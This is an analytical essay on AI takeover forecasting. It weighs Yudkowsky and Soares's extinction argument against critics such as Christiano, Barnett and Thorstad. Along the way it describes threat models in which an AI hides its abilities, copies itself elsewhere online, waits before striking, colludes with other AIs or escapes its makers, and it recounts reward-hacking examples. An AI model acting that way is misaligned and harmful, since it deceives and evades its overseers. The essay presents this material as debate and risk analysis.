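# Forecasting where advanced AI ends up without forecasting how it gets there

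## The question and the two sides

Researchers who expect artificial intelligence to surpass human beings disagree about which parts of that future anyone can forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are confident that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. They say they know much less about the years before that, including which systems will appear, when, and how governments will respond. Critics answer that people who cannot forecast those years have given little reason to trust their forecast of what comes later.

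On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky spent the afternoon and evening in a chatroom posting mostly hostile comments on "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Christiano then joined in, and the two debated their positions, starting with near-term predictions (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in every field before any catastrophe. In programming, "crappy coding assistants" would give way to slightly less crappy ones, until they sped up the work a great deal. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano thought in a different language. His own more confident statements were about what happens once AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides", like a rocket that meets wind and weather near the ground but has few forces acting on it above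 the atmosphere. He placed minds about as capable as human ones in the turbulent stretch, where he expected weird behavior but could not say what kind.

After a long exchange over what would count as AI speeding up research, Yudkowsky asked what Christiano's view prohibited in the near term, meaning what observations would count against it. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's own model seemed to predict crazy events at the end and none beforehand, "so I don't know what's prohibited". If no observation before the end could count against Yudkowsky's theory, none could count for it either. Christiano later said he could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences, but then Yudkowsky should not claim credit for a worldview that had made great predictions.

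Yudkowsky did have views about the years before superintelligence, though he held them loosely and did not think his conclusion depended on them. In the message just before Christiano's complaint, he had said that AI investment and revenues in the trillions of dollars sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Earlier that day he had written that he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly.

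### Endpoint, path and takeoff

In this dispute, the endpoint is the state of the world after someone has built superintelligence and it has acted, usually framed as either human extinction or human survival. The path is everything between now and then, including the sequence of AI systems, the dates, the events and people's responses. An endpoint forecast predicts only the final state, while a path forecast predicts something people can observe beforehand, such as a test result, a revenue figure or a kind of AI behavior.

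Takeoff is the part of the path in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano's essay defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano was therefore forecasting several years in which the economy would grow faster than any large economy ever has, and everyone would notice that something was happening. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth of about 5 percent a year and then sudden death for everyone, with no stage in between.

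The discontinuity side, chiefly Yudkowsky and Soares, expects AI to pass from manageable to uncontrollable in one short step. Gradualists, Christiano among them, expect AI's abilities and effects to grow through many visible intermediate stages. Christiano argued in his essay that the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen before superintelligence, and much less about what would happen after. Yudkowsky disliked that framing, but his own commentary partly supports it. He sketched a world in which Christiano turns out to be right. Someone uses fairly crude AI to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and permit more housing, and world output doubles in four years. Yudkowsky concluded that everyone in that world still dies. An outcome is path-independent if it is the same, or nearly as likely, whichever path the world takes, and Yudkowsky was treating extinction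 as path-independent.

### Who the parties are

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence, according to *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's critical review of his book with Soares. He soon came to think that building one would be a disaster and turned the organization, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), toward preventing it. Soares joined in 2014 and is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), is the fullest statement of their case for a general audience. Collier, who also takes the danger from AI seriously, credits Yudkowsky with founding the field of AI safety. She describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within it, since most researchers in the field now expect AI to develop with enough continuity for work on present systems to be useful.

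The September 2021 chat was one of a series that ran from early September to late November. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky opened the series, and others joined later, including the forecasting researchers Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. MIRI set up the channels on the chat service Discord, Soares moderated, and MIRI published the logs, deliberately leaving them raw. In MIRI's summary, Christiano argues that the technology for human-level general AI essentially existed already, in systems like the language model GPT-3, and only needed to be scaled up steadily over the coming decades. Yudkowsky argues that nobody yet knew how to build such AI, and that the discovery would come as a surprise and lead very quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world. Both men typed much of what they said in these logs quickly, late at night and with some irritation, which matters when an argument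 rests on a single line.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to resemble the slow spread of industry. Christiano later became the leading proponent of a gradual takeoff, though he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano is not an optimist either. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. Jordan News reported his warning that AI could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to make that risk acceptable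 (*OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, 2026).

Matthew Barnett, another critic, co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at under 20 percent. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory of AI motives is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. The three have a commercial stake in the answer, and their essay opens by acknowledging critics who say their work will destroy the world. Barnett and Christiano agree that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, but they differ widely on how much danger there is at the end of them.

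### Four claims that share a name

When someone says that the endpoint is easier to forecast than the path, the word may stand for any of four claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Someone will build it.
3. If developers build it with present methods, it will be misaligned, that is, it will pursue goals its makers did not intend.
4. If it is misaligned, it will kill everyone.

These claims need different kinds of support. Superintelligence is possible if physics allows it, and few people in this debate deny that it does. Whether anyone will build it depends on money, laws and decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that as an open question. The title of their book begins with "if", and they wrote it to persuade governments to stop the work. So their forecast is, strictly speaking, conditional on someone building superintelligence, and it rests on the claims about misalignment and killing.

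Barnett accepts that superintelligence is possible and does not dispute that people will build it one day, but disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in the rest of their argument. Barnett and colleagues say that the book's chapter on misalignment offers parables and almost no findings from actual AI systems, and that developers have so far made language models more obedient by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. The step from misalignment to extinction can be doubted separately. According to Collier, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they agree much less about whether humanity would die out as a result. On their book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than the alternatives but add that their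 title does not express complete certainty.

Keeping the claims separate matters because small doubts about each one compound. If a forecaster gives each of the four a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 percent. If someone does build superintelligence, two claims remain, and the chance of extinction is 81 percent. To reach 95 percent, the forecaster would need to be about 97.5 percent sure of each of those two. A good argument that superintelligence is possible doesn't justify that confidence, but someone who says "the endpoint is predictable" can easily treat it as if it did.

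A review of the book in Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question is about the path, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's account its answer should make little difference. Gradualists think it could decide the other two, because people would learn to align or contain AI in the years before superintelligence.

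### Expecting a sudden takeoff is a separate claim

Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff and also claims to see the endpoint better than the path. Readers often treat these as one view because he holds both, but they are logically separate. The claim that takeoff will be sudden is itself a forecast about the path. Someone can accept it and make many other forecasts about the path, or reject it and still think the endpoint is clearer than the path.

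The essay *Foom & Doom 1* expects a sudden takeoff but also predicts what comes before it. It predicts that a new kind of AI will replace today's language models, that going from seemingly irrelevant prototypes to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and that nobody will have put the new systems to practical use before they take over. Most of these predictions are about the path, and they are specific enough to be proved wrong. If companies spent a decade profitably selling systems of the new kind, each a little better than the last, that would be strong evidence against the essay's view.

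Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also on the book's website, they call an unprecedentedly fast takeoff "decently likely" but say they need only assume that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humanity, whether quickly or slowly. The accompanying *Resources for Part II* similarly describes the extinction story in the middle of the book as one of many possible illustrations, not a prediction.

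Collier thinks the book's case depends on a fast takeoff. The book argues that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, since a failed attempt would leave nobody to make another. Collier replies that if AI improves continuously, people will get many attempts on very similar systems, which undermines both the near-certainty of extinction and the book's policy proposals. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of Collier's review by denying that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. Collier's objection still counts against the book's level of confidence. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, but slow progress gives people a chance to find out, and anyone who is nearly certain of extinction even with slow progress needs a reason to think people will waste that chance.

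### What follows for policy

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what can be known, nobody can promise that a recognizable warning will come before the disaster. A government that waits for a certain sign before acting may never see it, or may see it only hours before the end. Quiet years in the meantime should not reassure anyone, because nobody had forecast visible trouble during them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore advise acting now, and would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips. A fair chance of a sudden takeoff is enough to make waiting dangerous, so the advice does not require certainty that takeoff will be sudden.

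If forecasters must instead earn trust by predicting the path correctly, the same proposal looks reckless. It would rely on a theory that has not passed a test to justify halting a major industry and letting governments decide who may own computers. Barnett and colleagues call the book's ideas a poor basis for public policy and would rely on the usual cycle of releasing systems, observing them and fixing problems. Gradualists who are more worried would use the warning that a slow takeoff would give. According to Astral Codex Ten, the slower the takeoff, the more worthwhile it is to build the capacity to steer governments and companies through it. If takeoff is fast, researchers must prepare technical solutions in advance, without any chance to experiment on the actual systems.

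Drastic action may not require near-certainty of disaster. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book, by arguing that hardly anyone could be more than 90 percent confident in everything that would have to go right in a race to superintelligence, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 percent risk, and that he knew of nobody who both put the risk at 10 percent and thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to lower it. His point about the book is fair, but it does not settle what a government should do about a one-in-ten risk. Barnett's own figure of under 20 percent is compatible with a risk of that size.

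Defense planners are used to preparing for events whose probability they cannot agree on, and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, recommends doing the same for AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to plan for several possible futures and to decide in advance which observations would make them reassess. Their examples include an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. These are all events on the way to advanced AI, so watching for them protects people only if they occur while there is still time to respond. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They call for monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as well as extend trends, and they concede that if the shortest forecasts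 are correct, events may overtake much of the preparation they describe.

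## The case for forecasting the outcome but not the path

### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their book by dividing questions about the future into hard calls, which nobody can answer reliably, and easy calls, which almost anyone can answer after finding the right way to look at them. They think good forecasting means looking for the easy calls. Their first example is that your lottery ticket will lose. Nobody can say how you will choose your numbers or how the draw will go, yet "all that uncertainty adds up to a very strong prediction" of a loss. Quirk quotes this passage in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favorable review. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of an ice cube, which will melt in hot water although nobody can follow its molecules.

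In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets, and one of them wins the jackpot. A forecaster can predict that a player will lose without knowing how they chose their ticket, because so few tickets win and no way of choosing improves the odds. In a raffle where half the tickets win a prize, a forecaster who knew just as little about the player's choice should put the chance of winning at 50 percent. The lottery comparison applies to AI only if outcomes in which people survive are similarly rare and no path makes them much more likely.

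Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. Some are modest, such as the claims that artificial minds will exceed human minds and that the chess program Stockfish will beat you. Others make up the book's thesis that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, will not dutifully serve its makers, and will repurpose the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to. The list also includes a failed forecast. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up high in the air, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her in their last chapter as a reason for hope.

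Yudkowsky and Soares treat much of the future as unpredictable, including when advanced AI will arrive. On their book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard wrote to warn the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. Forecasts that do give dates for AI have changed a lot. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the next breakthrough might take ten years or come tomorrow.

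They also say little about how AI will develop before then. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, writes that they spend little time on how quickly human-level AI may appear and evolve, which also leaves open the order in which it gains its abilities. How a superintelligence would attack is also hard to predict. Their best guess is that it would use technology that seems as strange and impossible to people as guns would have seemed to the Aztecs.

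*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which an AI named Sable escapes its makers and eventually kills everyone, but the story is only an illustration. The book's website explains that each choice in the story may seem plausible alone, but the whole story becomes very unlikely after a few of them. A story with ten choices, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of happening. The outcome can still be predictable because "many paths lead to the same destination". *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, the log of a 2021 debate between the two, includes a similar complaint from Yudkowsky. After sketching how an AI might hide its abilities and build a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, he objected that people treat any such sketch as the linchpin of his worldview and think the smallest departure from it refutes him.

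This defense is sound against objections to a single story. A flaw in Sable's plan makes only that story less likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares never said it was likely. To weaken their forecast, a critic needs a flaw that most of the stories they could have told would share. Kraus may have found one. In the book, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague spreads for years. If the other stories also need a society that notices so little, they have the same weakness.

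### The sum over paths

A standard rule of probability makes the claim exact. Divide the ways of reaching superintelligence into kinds that do not overlap and that together cover every case. The probability of an endpoint is then a sum over those kinds:

P(endpoint) = Σ P(path) × P(endpoint | path)

Each term is the probability that the world takes a certain kind of path, multiplied by the probability of the endpoint given that path. All the probabilities are conditional on somebody building superintelligence. The table gives invented figures for two forecasters who agree about the paths but disagree about where those paths lead.

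| Kind of path | Probability of the path | Extinction, forecaster A | Extinction, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project makes a sudden leap in secret | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Several companies race one another | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slow progress with visible accidents | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Slow progress under strict international control | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Forecaster A gets 0.9. A gives the outcome the same probability on every path, and the probabilities of the paths add up to 1, so A would get 0.9 whatever those probabilities were. A can therefore admit to knowing nothing about the path without changing the forecast. Forecaster B gets 0.38 + 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.77. If someone persuades B that the order of likelihood is the reverse, with international control the most probable path and a secret leap the least, B's forecast falls to 0.505. If B had no idea how likely the paths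 were, B could say only that the answer lies between 0.2 and 0.95.

If even one path is fairly safe, forecasting the outcome requires forecasting the path. Suppose extinction is certain on every path but one, and has a 20 percent chance on that one. A forecaster who puts the overall chance of extinction at 90 percent or more must then believe that the safer path has at most a 12.5 percent chance of being taken. That belief is a forecast about the path, and the forecaster needs separate evidence for it.

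The book's thesis excludes some of the safer paths from its forecast. As Kraus quotes it, the thesis covers a superintelligence that someone builds "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. If researchers first came to understand AI far better, and people then survived superintelligence, the book would not have been wrong. This restriction makes the forecast easier to defend but also narrower. It leaves open how likely researchers are to gain that understanding in time, which is a question about the path.

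### Two reasons to expect the same end on every path

Yudkowsky and Soares have a two-part argument for being in forecaster A's position. The first part is that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. As Kraus describes the process, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple algorithm adjusts those numbers over months as it processes trillions of words. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behavior line by line, and nobody can read the finished numbers and say what the system will do.

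The book uses "wanting" to describe behavior, without implying feelings. The chess engine Stockfish wants to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want, just as any successful chess engine will protect its queen. But training rewards what the system does, and different goals may produce the same good behavior until circumstances change.

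Researchers have seen this on a small scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the larger argument, describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys. It came to pursue keys as well as chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. Researchers rewarded another agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the example of evolution, which favored survival and reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream.

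The second part of the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the usual examples. An agent that wants to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone destroys it, so it has a reason to protect itself. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did. Resources, information and greater intelligence help with nearly any goal. Tarsney groups all of these under power.

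Extinction follows from there in a few steps. People occupy land and use energy and materials that an AI could put to its own purposes, and they might switch it off or build a rival. If the AI can easily remove them and its goal doesn't depend on their survival, removing them serves that goal.

If training gives unpredictable results, nobody can say what a superintelligence will want, which would normally make its behavior impossible to forecast. Instrumental convergence allows a forecast without that knowledge, because an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants something no human language has a word for would both benefit from more resources and less interference. The argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, which company builds it or how fast takeoff is. If the argument is right, every path that ends with a superintelligence trained by present methods carries a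 high risk of extinction, and the details of the path matter little.

### A philosopher's objection and a reply

Thorstad does not deny that power is useful. He distinguishes three claims:

1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

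The forecast of extinction depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents have more than one goal, but Thorstad thinks that advocates usually argue for Goal Realization and then treat the rest as if it followed. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek power over the whole world, partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing. So an advocate must show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

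Thorstad uses the same reasoning against the claim about training. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has a goal its makers did not want, but that goal would not kill anyone. Extinction requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that it outweighs everything people would lose. The agent with the keys was a very simple system, and Thorstad does not think its mistake, or any other known example, comes close to showing that training will go wrong on that scale.

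He also tested GPT-4o, a language model that he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange counts against the old picture of a literal-minded machine that cannot tell what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power, because a system can describe a moral reason without acting on it. Tarsney cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. On that view, training a system to reason very well about means does not guarantee that it cares about human welfare.

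Tarsney's paper replies to earlier work by two skeptics, Thorstad and Gallow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considered agents with randomly chosen desires and found that rationality does bias them toward certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve their present desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the goals these agents converge on.

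To show that power belongs on the list, Tarsney models an agent that faces a branching series of choices and chance events, with each branch ending in one of a fixed set of outcomes. The agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result as judged by its own preferences. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can represent them with a random utility function, which favors no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences. A goal is convergent if most agents of this kind would pursue it.

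Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a room where the agent can pick A, B or C. If the agent's preferences are random, it has a one in three chance of liking A best, in which case it does not care which door it takes. The other two times in three, it strictly prefers the second door, and it never strictly prefers the first. An observer who does not know the agent's preferences can therefore still predict that it will tend to keep its options open.

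The prediction fails when one door offers a choice between A and B and the other a choice between B and C. Neither set of options contains the other, so which door the agent picks depends on its preferences. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent goal, including power, ranks every option an agent might face. But an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, including whatever any other option would have given it. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have that chance.

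Tarsney's reply helps them, but it does not answer the bank example. Developers do not choose an AI's preferences at random. If training gives an AI a strong aversion to harming people, even alongside some unintended goals, the AI is more like Thorstad outside the bank than like Tarsney's random agent. The convergence argument can therefore support the forecast only if training also fails badly. Tarsney aims to defend only one premise and says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more pessimistic. They list instrumental convergence as one of three challenges to alignment. The other two are that AIs are likely to form goals that conflict with human ones and that alignment techniques so far have what they consider an uninspiring record.

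Tarsney's condition is also a problem for anyone who wants to assign an outcome the same probability on every path. An AI far ahead of everyone else has a much better chance of gaining near-absolute power than one that is closely watched and has rivals of similar ability. By his reasoning, a forecaster can infer less from instrumental convergence about the second AI than about the first.

### The chess model

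The discontinuity side's clearest example of a predictable outcome with an unpredictable path is a game of chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what he was predicting when he called Garry Kasparov a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. He could not predict different moves for the two men, because his guess for either would be the best move he could find himself. But he could predict that the game would end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

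Yudkowsky compared forecasting an outcome without its path to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city the passenger does not know. The passenger cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next corner but is confident of arriving. Yudkowsky added that this confidence requires the passenger to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

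Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A person considering a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident of its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses the same argument to prove that no person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, since that person would then be as intelligent as it was. The proof covers only actions, and Yampolskiy agrees that people may still be able to predict results.

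The confidence about outcomes is harder to explain. Arbital does so with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible next moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, yet anyone would expect RandomBlue to be much easier to beat. A move the observer thought unlikely is probably a strong one if Deep Blue makes it and a blunder if RandomBlue does. A forecaster who knows that a player chooses its moves to win therefore knows something about the result that no list of probabilities for the next move contains.

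This refutes the simplest objection to endpoint forecasts, that nobody can know where a process ends without knowing its steps. Arbital notes an exception for very simple, closed domains such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play and a superior mind cannot surprise them.

Chess players can even put a number on such forecasts. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference D between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score E, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point:

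E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The higher-rated player's expected score rises to about 0.91 with a gap of 400 points and about 0.99 with a gap of 800. Someone who has never played chess can therefore look up two ratings and make an excellent forecast of the result. The formula works because it summarizes a great many games between players who wanted to win, under rules that defined winning, from the same starting position. Any of these three conditions may fail to hold between people and AI.

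### Barnett's questions

Barnett rejects the chess argument as badly underspecified and questions the assumptions needed to apply it. For example, he asks why building a highly capable AI should mean playing a zero-sum game against it, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess is zero-sum by design, unlike most dealings between people. The discontinuity side can answer that an AI with a use for every available resource loses something whenever people keep any. That answer relies on instrumental convergence again, so on this point the chess model depends on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares and adds no separate support for it.

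Barnett also asks why there should be two players, all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence emerges, and that many of them might help stop any single one from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them on the human side, and that the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out. If so, there would be two sides, but only because alignment had failed almost everywhere. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent collusion on that scale.

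The forecast also depends on the AI wanting to win. Barnett says it might not be an agent at all, or might be an agent that does not want this kind of outcome. This is where the chess analogy differs most from advanced AI. Everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win, and the passenger knows where the driver wants to go. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody will know what a superintelligence wants, so they have to infer that it would want to defeat humanity as a means to something else. Thorstad disputes that inference.

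In an early comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that after superintelligence the world would probably settle into one of a small number of "attractors", each the best possible state according to some set of values. He thought the plausible values were those that many of the most influential people would hold when the first superintelligence appeared. This too forecasts the endpoint without the path, and it also assumes that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. But Bostrom's forecast allows several endpoints, depending on the superintelligence's goal, and human values could decide among them. His reasoning leads to near-certain extinction only if people cannot give a superintelligence their values.

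Finally, Barnett asks what counts as winning. An AI might only end up with more resources than people have, or it might kill everyone. A superintelligence that controlled 99 percent of the solar system's resources would have won by any ordinary standard, but people could still be living on the rest. It would need a further reason to kill everyone, such as wanting the last 1 percent or fearing what people would do with it.

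None of this counts much against the narrower claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity if it tried. This is the claim that chess supports well, and Quirk accepts it despite doubting some of the others. But even this claim depends on the two sides' starting positions.

### Playing with a piece missing

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of the fight, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing against Stockfish, rated about 3550. Under the Elo formula, the amateur would expect to win about one game in 1.3 million.

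Titotal, an amateur, played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and about half without its two bishops. Removing a rook helped much less. Titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game. The Elo formula doesn't account for missing pieces, and a large enough head start let the weaker player win easily without becoming any stronger.

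The experiment was somewhat unfair to the computer, since nobody had prepared Stockfish to play with a piece missing. Volunteers on an open-source project, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions of their engine to do that. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that one of them played without a knight against Hikaru Nakamura, the world's second-ranked player, and beat him 14–2 in a series of blitz games. In a later match, the engine played without a rook. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, says that Nakamura expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose again, 9.5–4.5. He drew a match of even faster games in which the engine played without its queen.

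Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 games with a queen against a knight. Players had three minutes each per game, and most soon switched to a version that added a second per move. In the slower version, the grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell did not come close to an even score. Felix Xie, who scored 25–32, was the only international master, the rank just below grandmaster, to come close. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won the prize with a score of 20–14 after a losing record on his first day.

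These results should make people less sure that a material advantage will protect them. Kaufman's colleagues did not expect such results when the project began. By the end of 2025, a human needed nearly the strength of an international master to break even in blitz against an engine playing without its queen. An extra queen was enough for titotal against Stockfish, but it would probably not be enough against an engine built for the handicap.

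More time to think helps the human a great deal, though. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine moved at blitz speed. Playing without a rook against opponents with an average rating of 2166, the engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, a performance rating of about 2321. In blitz games against some of the world's best players, with the same rook missing, it had performed at about 2909, nearly 600 points higher. The project estimates that in slow games the engine would be evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400 at rook odds, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading 4–3 in a slow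 match at knight odds with one game to play.

In chess, it is easy to predict that the stronger player will win from the normal starting position, but harder as that player's position gets worse or the weaker player gets more time. We can't learn from chess how large humanity's head start over AI would be. People begin with the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's computers, and titotal argues that this could be an overwhelming advantage if they discover a hostile AI early. But titotal concedes that the real world contains secrets, new technology and opportunities for betrayal, all of which favor the more intelligent side.

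Yudkowsky answers that the AI would not agree to start from a bad position. In his 2021 comments on Christiano's essay, he argued that an AI able to conceal 95 percent of what it was doing would wait and hide its abilities, and that an AI able to conceal everything would strike. People would learn that there was a contest only after they had lost their advantage. This is the best reply to the results from chess games that the engine starts with missing pieces, since an engine cannot delay the game until it has its queen back. The reply assumes that the AI would not lose its chance by waiting and that nobody would notice what it was hiding. Whether those assumptions are safe depends on how closely people watch their systems, how many rival AIs exist and how fast newer ones replace them, all of which are part of the path.

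## The case that a theory must earn trust on the path

If a hostile AI would wait and hide its abilities, as Yudkowsky argues, the years before it acts could look much the same whether he is right or wrong. Gradualists ask where his confidence comes from and why anyone else should share it, though they do not say that this refutes him.

### Credit for events along the way

In 2021 Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He said the offer came largely from frustration that Yudkowsky kept saying reality surprises people like Christiano, citing AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and GPT-3. Christiano answered that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, but that nobody could settle who had been surprised unless both of them stated predictions in advance. Otherwise, in five years,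 each would look back and see events as evidence for his own view.

Christiano said that his view of advanced AI was "related to beliefs and models that also bear on near-term questions". He thought those models were accurate, so he expected to forecast ordinary technological events better than Yudkowsky. For example, he guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. If AI products repeatedly went from almost no revenue to a great deal within a year, he would have to doubt his account of takeoff as well.

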